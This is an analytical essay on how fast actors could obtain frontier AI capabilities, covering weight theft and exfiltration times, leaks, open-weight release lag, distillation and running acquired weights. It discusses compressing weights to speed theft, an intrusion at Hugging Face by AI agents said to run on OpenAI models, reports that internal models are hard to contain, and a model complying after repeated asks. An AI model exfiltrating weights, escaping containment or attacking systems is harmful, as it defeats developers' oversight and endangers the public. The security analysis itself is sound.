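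If states had stolen frontier weights three times, and each theft had a one in ten chance of becoming public by now, there would still be a 73% chance that none was publicly known. The absence of known thefts is therefore only slightly more likely if there were no thefts than if there were three, so it is weak evidence that none happened. If the thieves were criminals and each theft had a nine in ten chance of becoming public, the chance that all three remained unknown would be only one in a thousand. These probabilities are invented, but the contrast would hold with quite different numbers.

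The Fireworks break-in also shows that a victim can be slow to learn what it has lost, even when it knows about the break-in. In its first notice, on 9 October, Fireworks said it had found no sign that anyone had reached model data. The notice that mentioned incomplete models came a month later, after outside investigators had reviewed the evidence. A developer that never noticed the break-in would not investigate, because a theft leaves the original file in place.

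One defence is to hide a mark in the weights that identifies any copy as the developer's. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes such marks as cheap and effective, but the developer has to obtain the copy to check for the mark. It would have little chance of obtaining one from a state that ran the model only in its own secure facilities.

### How long a theft takes

A thief first has to find a way into the developer's systems and reach the weights. This may take months or years, and nobody outside the operation can see how far along it is. The thief then has to get the file out, and the time for that is easy to work out:

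> transfer time = file size ÷ transfer speed

The 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1-405B would take 1.8 hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, a common speed for an office connection. RAND expects frontier models to take up terabytes, and five terabytes would take about 11 hours. At a tenth of that speed, five terabytes would take less than five days, compared with 145 days for the training run in the earlier example.

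Defenders can make this stage much longer. Under the Task Force's draft, the weights would stay in an enclave, a separate network inside a single building, and hardware would cap how fast data could leave. The cap would work even if nobody noticed the intruder. A cap of about 26 kilobytes a second would stretch the theft of 810 gigabytes to a year. A token of text is roughly four bytes, so the model could still send about 6,400 tokens a second, enough for about 130 conversations at 50 tokens a second each. That might be plenty for a research team, but it would be far too little for a public chatbot.

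This is probably why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about rate limits. Some called them incredibly useful, with little burden on legitimate users, and others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal work. Rate limits work best for a very large model with few users. The Task Force assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and says a lab would need other controls if they weren't.

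*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the outputs of a model that has to serve the public for signs that someone is smuggling the weights out. The checks are meant to lengthen a secret transfer from minutes and hours to days and years. Better compression could undo some of this, since *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* found that compressing the weights could cut a transfer from months to days.

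All these limits apply to networks. Someone could avoid them by walking out with a hard drive, so the draft also relies on searches, guards and rules that no one may be alone with the most sensitive equipment.

Sagan measures latency from the decision to acquire the capability, but a state can do most of the work of a theft before it makes that decision. Intelligence services routinely break into foreign networks and keep their access in case they need it. RAND cites press reports that American agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of "implants" in other people's systems. A state that already had a foothold near a lab's weights would only need to transfer them, which might take hours. It would be in the same position as the state in the IAEA's conversion table that has already built and tested all its plants. Inspectors have some chance of finding an enrichment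 plant, but an inventory of the state's own equipment would never reveal a foothold in someone else's network.

A thief who already has access to a developer's systems can also wait until the developer has finished a model worth taking, whereas someone training a model has to commit to a design months before seeing the result.

### Models that only a thief could get

A state that is content with published models does not need to steal any. Theft is worth the expense because it can reach models that developers keep to themselves, which may now be much better than the ones they sell. The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources and describes internal systems at the two companies that are far more capable than anything either has released. Some employees doubt that the companies can ever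 release them safely.

The report relies on people describing their own employers' secrets, and "far more capable" is too vague to convert into months of progress. But developers have to test a model before they can sell it, so there is always some gap between internal and released models, and it could grow. Staff at both companies have been debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, offer only narrow products based on them, or stop training stronger ones. If they kept the models internal, a state that relied on downloading open models or paying for access would fall further behind the frontier unless it could steal the weights.

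An internal model should be easier to protect, because without public users a lab could strictly cap the model's outputs. The SL5 Task Force's main example is a lab close to automating its own research, whose most valuable model does that research and may never go on sale. Thiergart and colleagues expect other states to have strong reasons to steal such a model or to stop a rival from having it. But the protection they describe is due in 2028 or 2029, and the internal models that worry the employees already exist.

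Whoever stole one of these models would also have to control it. According to Mills's sources, the strongest systems have been difficult and sometimes impossible to contain, even in internal tests. The thief would have to manage without the people who built the model and know how it behaves. A cautious government might therefore run it only in isolation, which would limit what the government gained from the theft.

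## Leaks and open release

A state that steals a model gains most if nobody else has it. Leaks and deliberate open releases both make the model available to everyone, and nobody can undo either. Large models usually circulate through websites such as Hugging Face or as torrents, in which every computer that downloads the file also passes pieces of it to others. A website can delete its copy, but a torrent has no central server to switch off, and people keep the copies they have already downloaded.

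### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and invited researchers to apply for the weights. About a week later, on 3 March, a torrent of the weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) reports that the uploader used the pseudonym "llamanon" and that the torrent held the versions with 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Someone then posted the link on Meta's GitHub page for the model. By 4 March, a user quoted in gHacks' *Brace for impact* was running the smaller version in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a top gaming card of the time could provide.

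The file presumably came from someone Meta had given access, but llamanon was never publicly identified. Meta sent takedown notices to some sites and said it would keep sharing models with researchers. The copies stayed in circulation, and in July Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

LLaMA was well behind the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after the leak, and Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126 on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, scores only 113. That 13-point gap is larger than the average 8-point gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026.

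The other leak came in late January 2024, when a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan and Hugging Face. Its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French AI company, and within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the connection. VentureBeat quotes Mensch blaming an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The file was a copy of an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. The copy was quantised, meaning that each weight took up fewer bits. In a comment on Hugging Face, Mensch suggested that the uploader might consider attribution, but he didn't demand that the site remove the file.

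The Decoder reported that Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, in most early tests by hobbyists. On one benchmark it beat every model except GPT-4, which was ten months old by then. But anyone could already download Mixtral, so the leak only slightly improved what was freely available. Mistral had also watermarked the file, which may have helped show whose copy it was but couldn't reverse the leak.

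Both files seem to have come from people authorized to have them. Sharing weights with many outsiders therefore makes leaks more likely, and the leading labs now share theirs with very few. A leak of a current frontier model would more likely come from an employee, or from a thief who decided to publish the weights, as happened at NovelAI. It would also matter far more than these two leaks did, because every state with enough chips to run the model would reach the frontier on the same day.

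### Open models in late 2026

Developers now publish much stronger models than any that have leaked, and most of the best ones are Chinese. The leader in early December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November that the weights were on Hugging Face. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model in the "3T" class, meaning roughly three trillion weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, explains that Moonshot started from its July model, Kimi K3, and gave it much more reinforcement learning. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 104 billion of its 2.78 trillion weights for any one token, which reduces computation but not file size.

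GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) published in June, is about a quarter of that size. The cloud company Vultr lists it at 753 billion weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Other licences are stricter, and Epoch AI's database marks Google's Gemma 4 as restricted in use. Such terms matter to a company that could be sued, but a government running the model in secret can ignore them.

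People who download a model get the finished weights but usually not the information needed to reproduce them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

Open models have also become more useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out that DeepSeek-R1 caused a stir in January 2025 but nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think Kimi K3 and Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

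How close open models come to closed ones depends heavily on the task. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on a test of command-line work, almost level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But it scores 31.5% on rebuilding whole programs, against 65.0% for a closed model, and 39.4% on very hard exam questions without tools, against 65.8%.

### How researchers measure the release lag

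The release lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it first appears in an open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. The scores come from an index built for comparing models over time.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release |
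|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta, US) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, China) | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon, US) | December 2026 | 175 days |

These are the shortest lags for each model. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days on 4 November to 93 days on 3 December.

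Epoch AI allows for this by averaging over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is generous because an open model counts as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of simulations that resample the benchmark results. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

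Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, shows why the choice of test matters. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released 153 days earlier. On the strict test, it had therefore not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro. But its score has an uncertainty range of about 148 to 159, so on the generous test it could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro and even some newer models.

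Mozilla estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones by comparing the length of the tasks they can complete, using data from the evaluation group METR. The longest tasks closed models could complete were 1.74 times as long as the longest for open models, and the closed models' limit was doubling every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is about 0.8 of a doubling, which gives a lag of 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

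The true lag is probably longer. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared eight private benchmarks with nine public ones and found a lag of 8–10 months on the private benchmarks and 4–6 months on the public ones. All these estimates also leave out the gap between the labs' internal models and the ones they sell.

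The lag on a specific capability is more useful for judging danger than an average lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on hacking. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it used few networks. For most of 2025 the lag had been 6–10 months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking ability, and put its overall ability at the level of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

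In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six or seven months earlier. The lag on hacking may have widened again, since two closed models made unusually large jumps in April 2026, or the result may only reflect a different test.

The lag of open models behind closed ones has shown no clear trend since 2024. An earlier study by Epoch AI put the average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 at three months, slightly less than in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?* dates the smallest gap to January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, while Raschka places Llama 3.1 closer to the frontier than R1. On public tests, the best open models have mostly stayed two to six months behind, even as closed models have improved greatly.

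### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

Hugging Face's response to its July break-in shows how downloaded weights can help an organisation that has not trained a comparable model. Shen reported in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) that the intruding AI agents ran on OpenAI's models. The agents left a log of more than 17,000 events, which Hugging Face wanted to analyse with AI to work out what had happened.

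Hugging Face's staff first tried closed frontier models over the internet. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used its own machines to run GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published a month earlier. The model helped reconstruct the order of events, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, no stolen credentials or other attack data left the company.

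Running GLM-5.2 takes powerful hardware but not a training cluster. *GLM 5.2*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, uses a single machine with eight H200 chips. Epoch AI estimates that training GLM-4.7, Z.ai's model from six months earlier, took 4.4×10²⁴ operations. At 40% of their peak speed, those eight chips would need about 44 years for that training run alone.

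The same qualities help attackers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, and AISI said safeguards barely hindered its own tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after being asked again a few times. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

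### A latency figure that everyone shares

For an actor that can run open models but not train its own, the release lag gives a rough estimate of latency:

> time left to wait ≈ release lag − time since the capability appeared in a closed model

If open models lag closed ones by four months and a closed model gained some capability a month ago, the wait is about three months. If the capability is older than the lag, the actor can probably download it today. The estimate doesn't depend on how many chips the actor has, provided it has enough for inference, so the same estimate applies to most governments and many companies and criminal groups.

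Waiting for a downloadable model can be as fast as training one. A state would need about 120,000 H100s to finish the 145-day example run in four months, and about 68,000 to beat a seven-month wait. A state with a single suitable machine could instead wait the four to seven months and download a model.

This comparison makes training look slightly harder than it is, because matching an existing model takes less computing than being the first to reach its level. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8×10²⁴ operations, about 1/86 as many as Grok 4, and gives Kimi K2.5 a slightly higher score. With Moonshot's training recipe, 10,000 H100s could do that run in 17 days. A state would need the recipe to do this, but any state can already download Kimi K2.5.

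The amount of hardware needed for a given capability also falls over time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. An actor with almost no hardware therefore also has a latency, some months longer than that of a better-equipped actor.

An actor that waits for an open release can't control the release lag as it could its own training schedule, because someone else decides what to publish and when. It will also never be ahead of the closed frontier, so waiting is useless to a state that wants a lead over its rivals. Waiting is enough for an actor that wants one particular dangerous capability and doesn't mind if others got it first.

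AISI treats the same interval as preparation time for defenders. Those with access to the best closed models get a few months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use similar abilities without safeguards.

### Would restricting open models help?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access moves the risk somewhere harder to see. Most countries can't train a frontier model, so open weights are one of their few ways to have AI that no foreign company can switch off. Gomes expects that if governments took open weights away without offering a supervised alternative, people would turn to informal channels, foreign clouds and providers outside Western rules. The evidence comes mostly from related cases. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips, and in a Gartner survey of 302 security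 leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

These cases show that people get around bans, but both involve products that already existed in large numbers. If a developer never publishes a model, there are no copies to trade on a black market unless someone steals one. Gomes's argument is therefore much stronger against banning models that are already public than against holding back the next one.

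Gomes also points out that closed models have some of the same weaknesses. In a 2024 experiment, researchers used OpenAI's customisation service to remove much of the safety training from GPT-3.5 with ten examples, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI can monitor that service, change it or close a customer's account. AISI's main worry about open release is that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, whatever it later learns about the model's dangers. Gomes would instead put controls in the chips to prove what is running on them and limit unapproved work. Chips already sold lack these controls, and physical access would be as much of a problem for the controls as it is for encrypted weights.

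Both camps cite the Hugging Face case. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as arguing that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Papadatos seems right about hospitals, which rarely have a security team that could do what Hugging Face did. But Delangue has a point that defenders with such a team need a model that won't refuse their requests.

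Open release helps someone estimating latency because it is visible. An inspector can download the same weights, test them, and learn the minimum that every other holder can do. If developers instead passed weights privately to chosen governments and customers, fewer actors would have them. That may well reduce the danger but make it harder to measure, because the inspector would first have to find out who had the weights.

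A single government can't do much about this. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in August that the United States was considering a ban on open-weight models. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated and rejected one. A ban could have kept American companies from publishing or hosting weights, but the strongest open models come from China.

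### Will developers keep publishing strong models?

Publishing weights is partly a business decision, and companies change their minds. Meta did more than anyone to make open weights normal, but it released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own service. Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Others have moved the opposite way, such as Amazon, which published Ergo on 1 December. China has drafted export controls on some AI technologies, which could make its labs more careful about publishing.

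A developer can also limit a model's capabilities before publishing it. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the later stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). On Moonshot's own test of writing exploits, the score fell from 90.5% to 81.0%, which means the model fails about twice as often. It still succeeds on most attempts, and someone with the right data could train the skill back in. Still, the result suggests that the lag for dangerous capabilities could grow longer than the lag for ordinary ones if more developers did this and did it more thoroughly.

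The lag also depends on the choices of very few companies. On 3 December, Raschka put the best American open model 177 days behind the frontier, against 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers had stopped publishing that day, new capabilities would have taken roughly three months longer to become downloadable. If everyone had stopped, the lag would have grown by a day each day. But Kimi K3.1 Pro would have remained available, and an actor that wanted only its capabilities could still have downloaded it.

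## Distillation and further training of open models

An actor that downloads an open-weight model gets only what a developer chose to publish. To get a better model, it still has to train, but it doesn't have to start with random weights and web text. It can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, or continue training a downloaded open-weight model.

### How distillation works

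In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model (the teacher), collects the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to predict them token by token. A good answer to a hard maths problem shows the working, which most web text leaves out, so the student learns more from each token of it than from a token of typical web text.

Distillation had a stricter meaning in the original 2015 method, where the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that this is impossible with models sold over the internet, because the sellers provide only the text, not those probabilities.

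A student model easily picks up its teacher's habits of reasoning and writing, including unwanted ones. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says this is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude. Students pick up broad knowledge less well, especially if they are small. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores for students that learned from DeepSeek-R1. One with 1.5 billion weights scored 83.9% on a set of maths problems, compared with 97.3% for R1. On hard science questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%, it scored 33.8%, compared with 71.5% for R1.

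Training on a teacher model's outputs takes little computing. Suppose a developer trained a model of Kimi K2.5's size, which uses 32 billion of its weights for each token, on 400 billion tokens from a teacher. That would take 7.7×10²² operations (six per active weight per token), or about five hours on 10,000 H100s. But training Kimi K2.5 took about 75 times as many operations, and a student that hasn't been through that kind of training can't learn much from a strong teacher. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found that using a teacher's outputs to train models to reason was an efficient use of computing only for students with at least 7 billion weights.

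The student also needs its own reinforcement learning. Generating attempts at tasks uses most of the compute at this stage, and Lambert points out that another model's attempts can't replace the student's own.

Distillation also requires running the teacher model. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) counted the teacher's computation in experiments on small models, and in two of three cases distillation used more computation than ordinary training. If a distiller pays for access to the teacher, that computation runs on the seller's chips. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute" and thinks getting access to a forbidden model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. An inspector who counted only the distiller's chips would miss the computation done on the seller's.

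### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It alleges that since at least late 2024 they have used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It also alleges that this breached the American companies' terms and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

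The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They write that it gives the companies "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and makes a frontier model cheaper to train, but their summary gives no figure for either. They also call the well-known figure of $5.6 million for DeepSeek's training cost misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek got through distillation.

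Some of the advisory's details can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out in January. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but then the advisory's dates are wrong.

Anthropic had made a narrower accusation in February. It counted 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Lambert thought DeepSeek's share was too small to matter, but estimated that the other two had together collected 150–400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. Anthropic could count only the use of its own models, so the totals may be much higher.

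China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry said that distillation is a common, neutral technique, that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that China would take countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reported that Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, had not read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance. The six companies did not immediately comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. Shepparton News reported that DeepSeek has previously said it trained V3 on data collected from the web and did not intentionally use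 OpenAI's outputs.

The ministry is right that American developers distill Chinese models. But DeepSeek publishes its weights for others to use, while the American companies forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. This difference affects who broke the rules, but not how much time distillation saves in building a model.

### How much distillation saves

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer get close to broad frontier abilities with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. It says the evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, for example, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Savings on a single skill can be far larger. Epoch AI found that, for maths problems alone, distilling R1 cut pre-training compute by a factor of a hundred or more.

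Others think distillation matters less than the agencies suggest. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, describes distilled data as mostly a starting point for reinforcement learning, which produces the big improvements. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that a model could learn to reason by reinforcement learning without such data, though less efficiently. Beren expects that if Chinese labs lost access to American models, they could pay human experts for examples instead, as American labs do. In *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Interconnected also expects losing access to be only a temporary setback, worst for the independent labs.

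Beren works at Zyphra, a company that distills, and Lambert builds open models, so neither is neutral. But their argument about reinforcement learning is specific, and Epoch AI makes it too. The agencies say in their advisory that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to affect K3. Both could be partly right, since a developer can collect a lot of data without gaining much from it.

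A distiller also can't start until the teacher model is available, and the leading labs may keep their best models internal. The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, which would make the data less useful.

### Training an open model further

Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes an AI code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Users soon noticed references to Kimi in it, and Cursor confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued pre-training on a large amount of data, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Reinforcement learning raised both the model's average score and its best score over several attempts at the same task. This suggests that the model became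 more consistent and also learned to solve problems it could not solve before.

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that, according to a Cursor executive, only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8×10²⁴ operations, which would make the total about 2.3×10²⁵, of which Cursor did 1.7×10²⁵. Training Composer 2 on 10,000 H100s would take 67 days from scratch and 50 days from the Kimi weights.

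Cursor did even more of its own training for the next version, Composer 2.5, from May. It used the same base, but Cursor's training made up 85% of the total, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. Using the existing base still saved 17 days, out of the 112 that the whole job would now take.

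These figures understate the head start because they leave out the experiments behind the base model. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. A company that downloads the base model doesn't have to repeat those experiments or collect trillions of tokens of text.

A smaller project used both shortcuts. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect started from the base version of Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air and trained it for two months, including experiments, on 512 H200 chips. The team first trained it on about 217 billion tokens from public datasets that contain reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. That amount is within Lambert's range for what Moonshot and MiniMax took from Claude, and Prime Intellect could download the data. The team then used reinforcement learning. The finished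 model beat Z.ai's own finished version of GLM-4.5-Air on all six benchmarks, by about one to eight points.

Prime Intellect doesn't give a total, but two months on those 512 chips at 40% of peak speed would be about 1.1×10²⁴ operations. The actual total is probably lower, since chips usually achieve less of their peak speed when generating text. GLM-4.5-Air, the open base, uses 12 billion weights per token. If Z.ai trained it on 16 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, the training took about 1.2×10²⁴ operations, or another 65 days on the same chips. Starting from the open base therefore cut the computing time roughly in half.

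Even fewer chips can change the weights of a much larger model. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on GLM-5.2 using 64 Nvidia GB300 chips. Half generated attempts at coding tasks and the other half updated the weights.

### The head start from enriched uranium

A state that starts from partly enriched uranium has a similar advantage, and physicists can calculate how large it is. They measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. A plant splits its feed into an enriched product and a depleted waste stream, called tails, and the work depends on the amounts of all three and their shares of uranium-235:

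> work = P × V(*x*ₚ) + T × V(*x*ₜ) − F × V(*x*f), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*))

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and each *x* is the share of uranium-235 in that material. With tails of 0.3%, a kilogram of 90% uranium takes 218 kilograms of natural uranium and about 193 units of work. If the state starts from 20% uranium, it needs only 4.6 kilograms of feed and about 18.5 units. About nine tenths of the work is therefore already done at 20%, even though 20% looks much closer to natural uranium than to 90%. Most of the work goes into removing uranium-238, and by the time the uranium reaches 20%, the plant has discarded more than 213 of the 218 kilograms.

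A plant that does 5,000 units of work a year would need about 50 weeks to turn natural uranium into 25 kilograms of 90% uranium, roughly a bomb's worth. Starting from 20% material, it would need about five weeks with the same centrifuges, so an inspector who counted only centrifuges could be wrong about the time by a factor of ten. The IAEA's conversion times aren't precise enough to show this difference, because they group natural uranium with everything else below 20%.

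The head start from enriched uranium depends only on the enrichment levels and the amount of material, but the head start from an open model also depends on what the actor wants to build. Training Kimi K2.5 accounted for a quarter of the operations used to produce Composer 2 but only 15% of those used for Composer 2.5. For someone who wanted only a small change to Kimi K2.5, almost all the work would already be done. The share supplied by a given open model falls as developers do more reinforcement learning, but some developers also publish the resulting models, so newer open models give a bigger head start.

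### Fewer operations on the same chips

Both shortcuts reduce the total operations in the training-interval formula and leave the rest of it alone:

> training interval = total operations × (1 − *h*) ÷ *s* ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

Here *h* is the share of the work that the starting weights already contain, and *s* is the factor by which distillation reduces what remains. For the example run of 5×10²⁶ operations, with H100s at 40% of peak speed, this gives:

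| Starting point | Operations left | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no teacher | 5×10²⁶ | 145 days | 1,447 days |
| Base with a quarter of the work done, as for Composer 2 | 3.8×10²⁶ | 109 days | 1,085 days |
| Distillation that saves a factor of three | 1.7×10²⁶ | 48 days | 482 days |
| Distillation that saves a factor of five | 1×10²⁶ | 29 days | 289 days |
| Base with nine tenths of the work done, as for 20% uranium | 5×10²⁵ | 14 days | 145 days |

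The factors of three and five illustrate Epoch AI's "several-fold", and the last row is hypothetical. An actor that used both shortcuts would probably save less than the formula implies, because an open model may already have learned much of what the teacher could teach it.

Doubling the number of chips still halves the time in every row, so the chip stock still matters for an actor that has to do any training. But an actor with 10,000 chips and nine-tenths of the work already done finishes as soon as one with 100,000 chips that starts from scratch. To convert a chip count into days, an inspector would also need to know which weights the actor can start from and which models it can query.

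## What acquired weights need to run, and what they do not supply

An actor that acquires finished weights still has to run them. Several companies have described how they got Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 running, which makes it a good example of what that takes.

### From a file to a working model

Memory usually determines the minimum number of chips needed to run a model. K3 has 2.78 trillion weights, most of them in a four-bit format, and the file is about 1.56 terabytes, according to a post on Hugging Face. Downloading it at one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours. The model uses only about 104 billion weights for each token, but the selection changes from token to token, so the chips have to keep all 2.78 trillion in fast memory. They also need memory for a cache of intermediate results from each conversation, which saves them from reprocessing the whole text for every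 new token.

According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), Kimi K3 barely fits on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, each with 288 gigabytes of memory, and needs at least 16 of the smaller B200s. The *Kimi K3* guide for SGLang, a rival program for running models, lists 16 H200s, 32 H100s, or 32 cards from Huawei's Ascend A3 series, so a state that can't buy Nvidia chips could still run K3.

An inspector who compares chips only by speed would underestimate how much a B300 contributes to holding K3. A chip of the B300's generation is a little over twice as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but one B300 can replace four H100s for holding K3 because it has 3.6 times as much memory.

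The chips also need serving software, which splits the weights among them and schedules users' requests. K3's design was new, so existing programs could not run it well. Moonshot shared the architecture in advance, and engineers from vLLM, Nvidia and AMD wrote new code in time for the release. But Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, found that vLLM was unusable for long coding sessions on AMD's chips in the first week.

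A thief gets no such help from the developer. A thief could try to take the developer's serving code, which may be on the same servers as the weights, but it may be written for chips the thief doesn't have, such as those Google designs for itself. A thief who had to write new code could get a downloaded model to help. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a chip. Missing software would therefore probably delay a capable state by weeks or months rather than years.

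Whoever writes the software has to know the model's architecture, meaning the order in which the chips combine the weights. The file reveals much of this, since the names and sizes of its tables of numbers indicate how many layers there are and what kind. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its report on weights, notes that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. But a model also has settings that are not weights. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists K3's settings, which include two constants, 4 and 25, in a formula that the chips apply inside every layer. With the wrong constants, the output would get worse or turn into nonsense. Moonshot published K3's settings. A thief who took only a model's weights might have to find its settings by trial and error, but the file that holds them is tiny, so anyone who can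 smuggle out a terabyte of weights can probably take it too.

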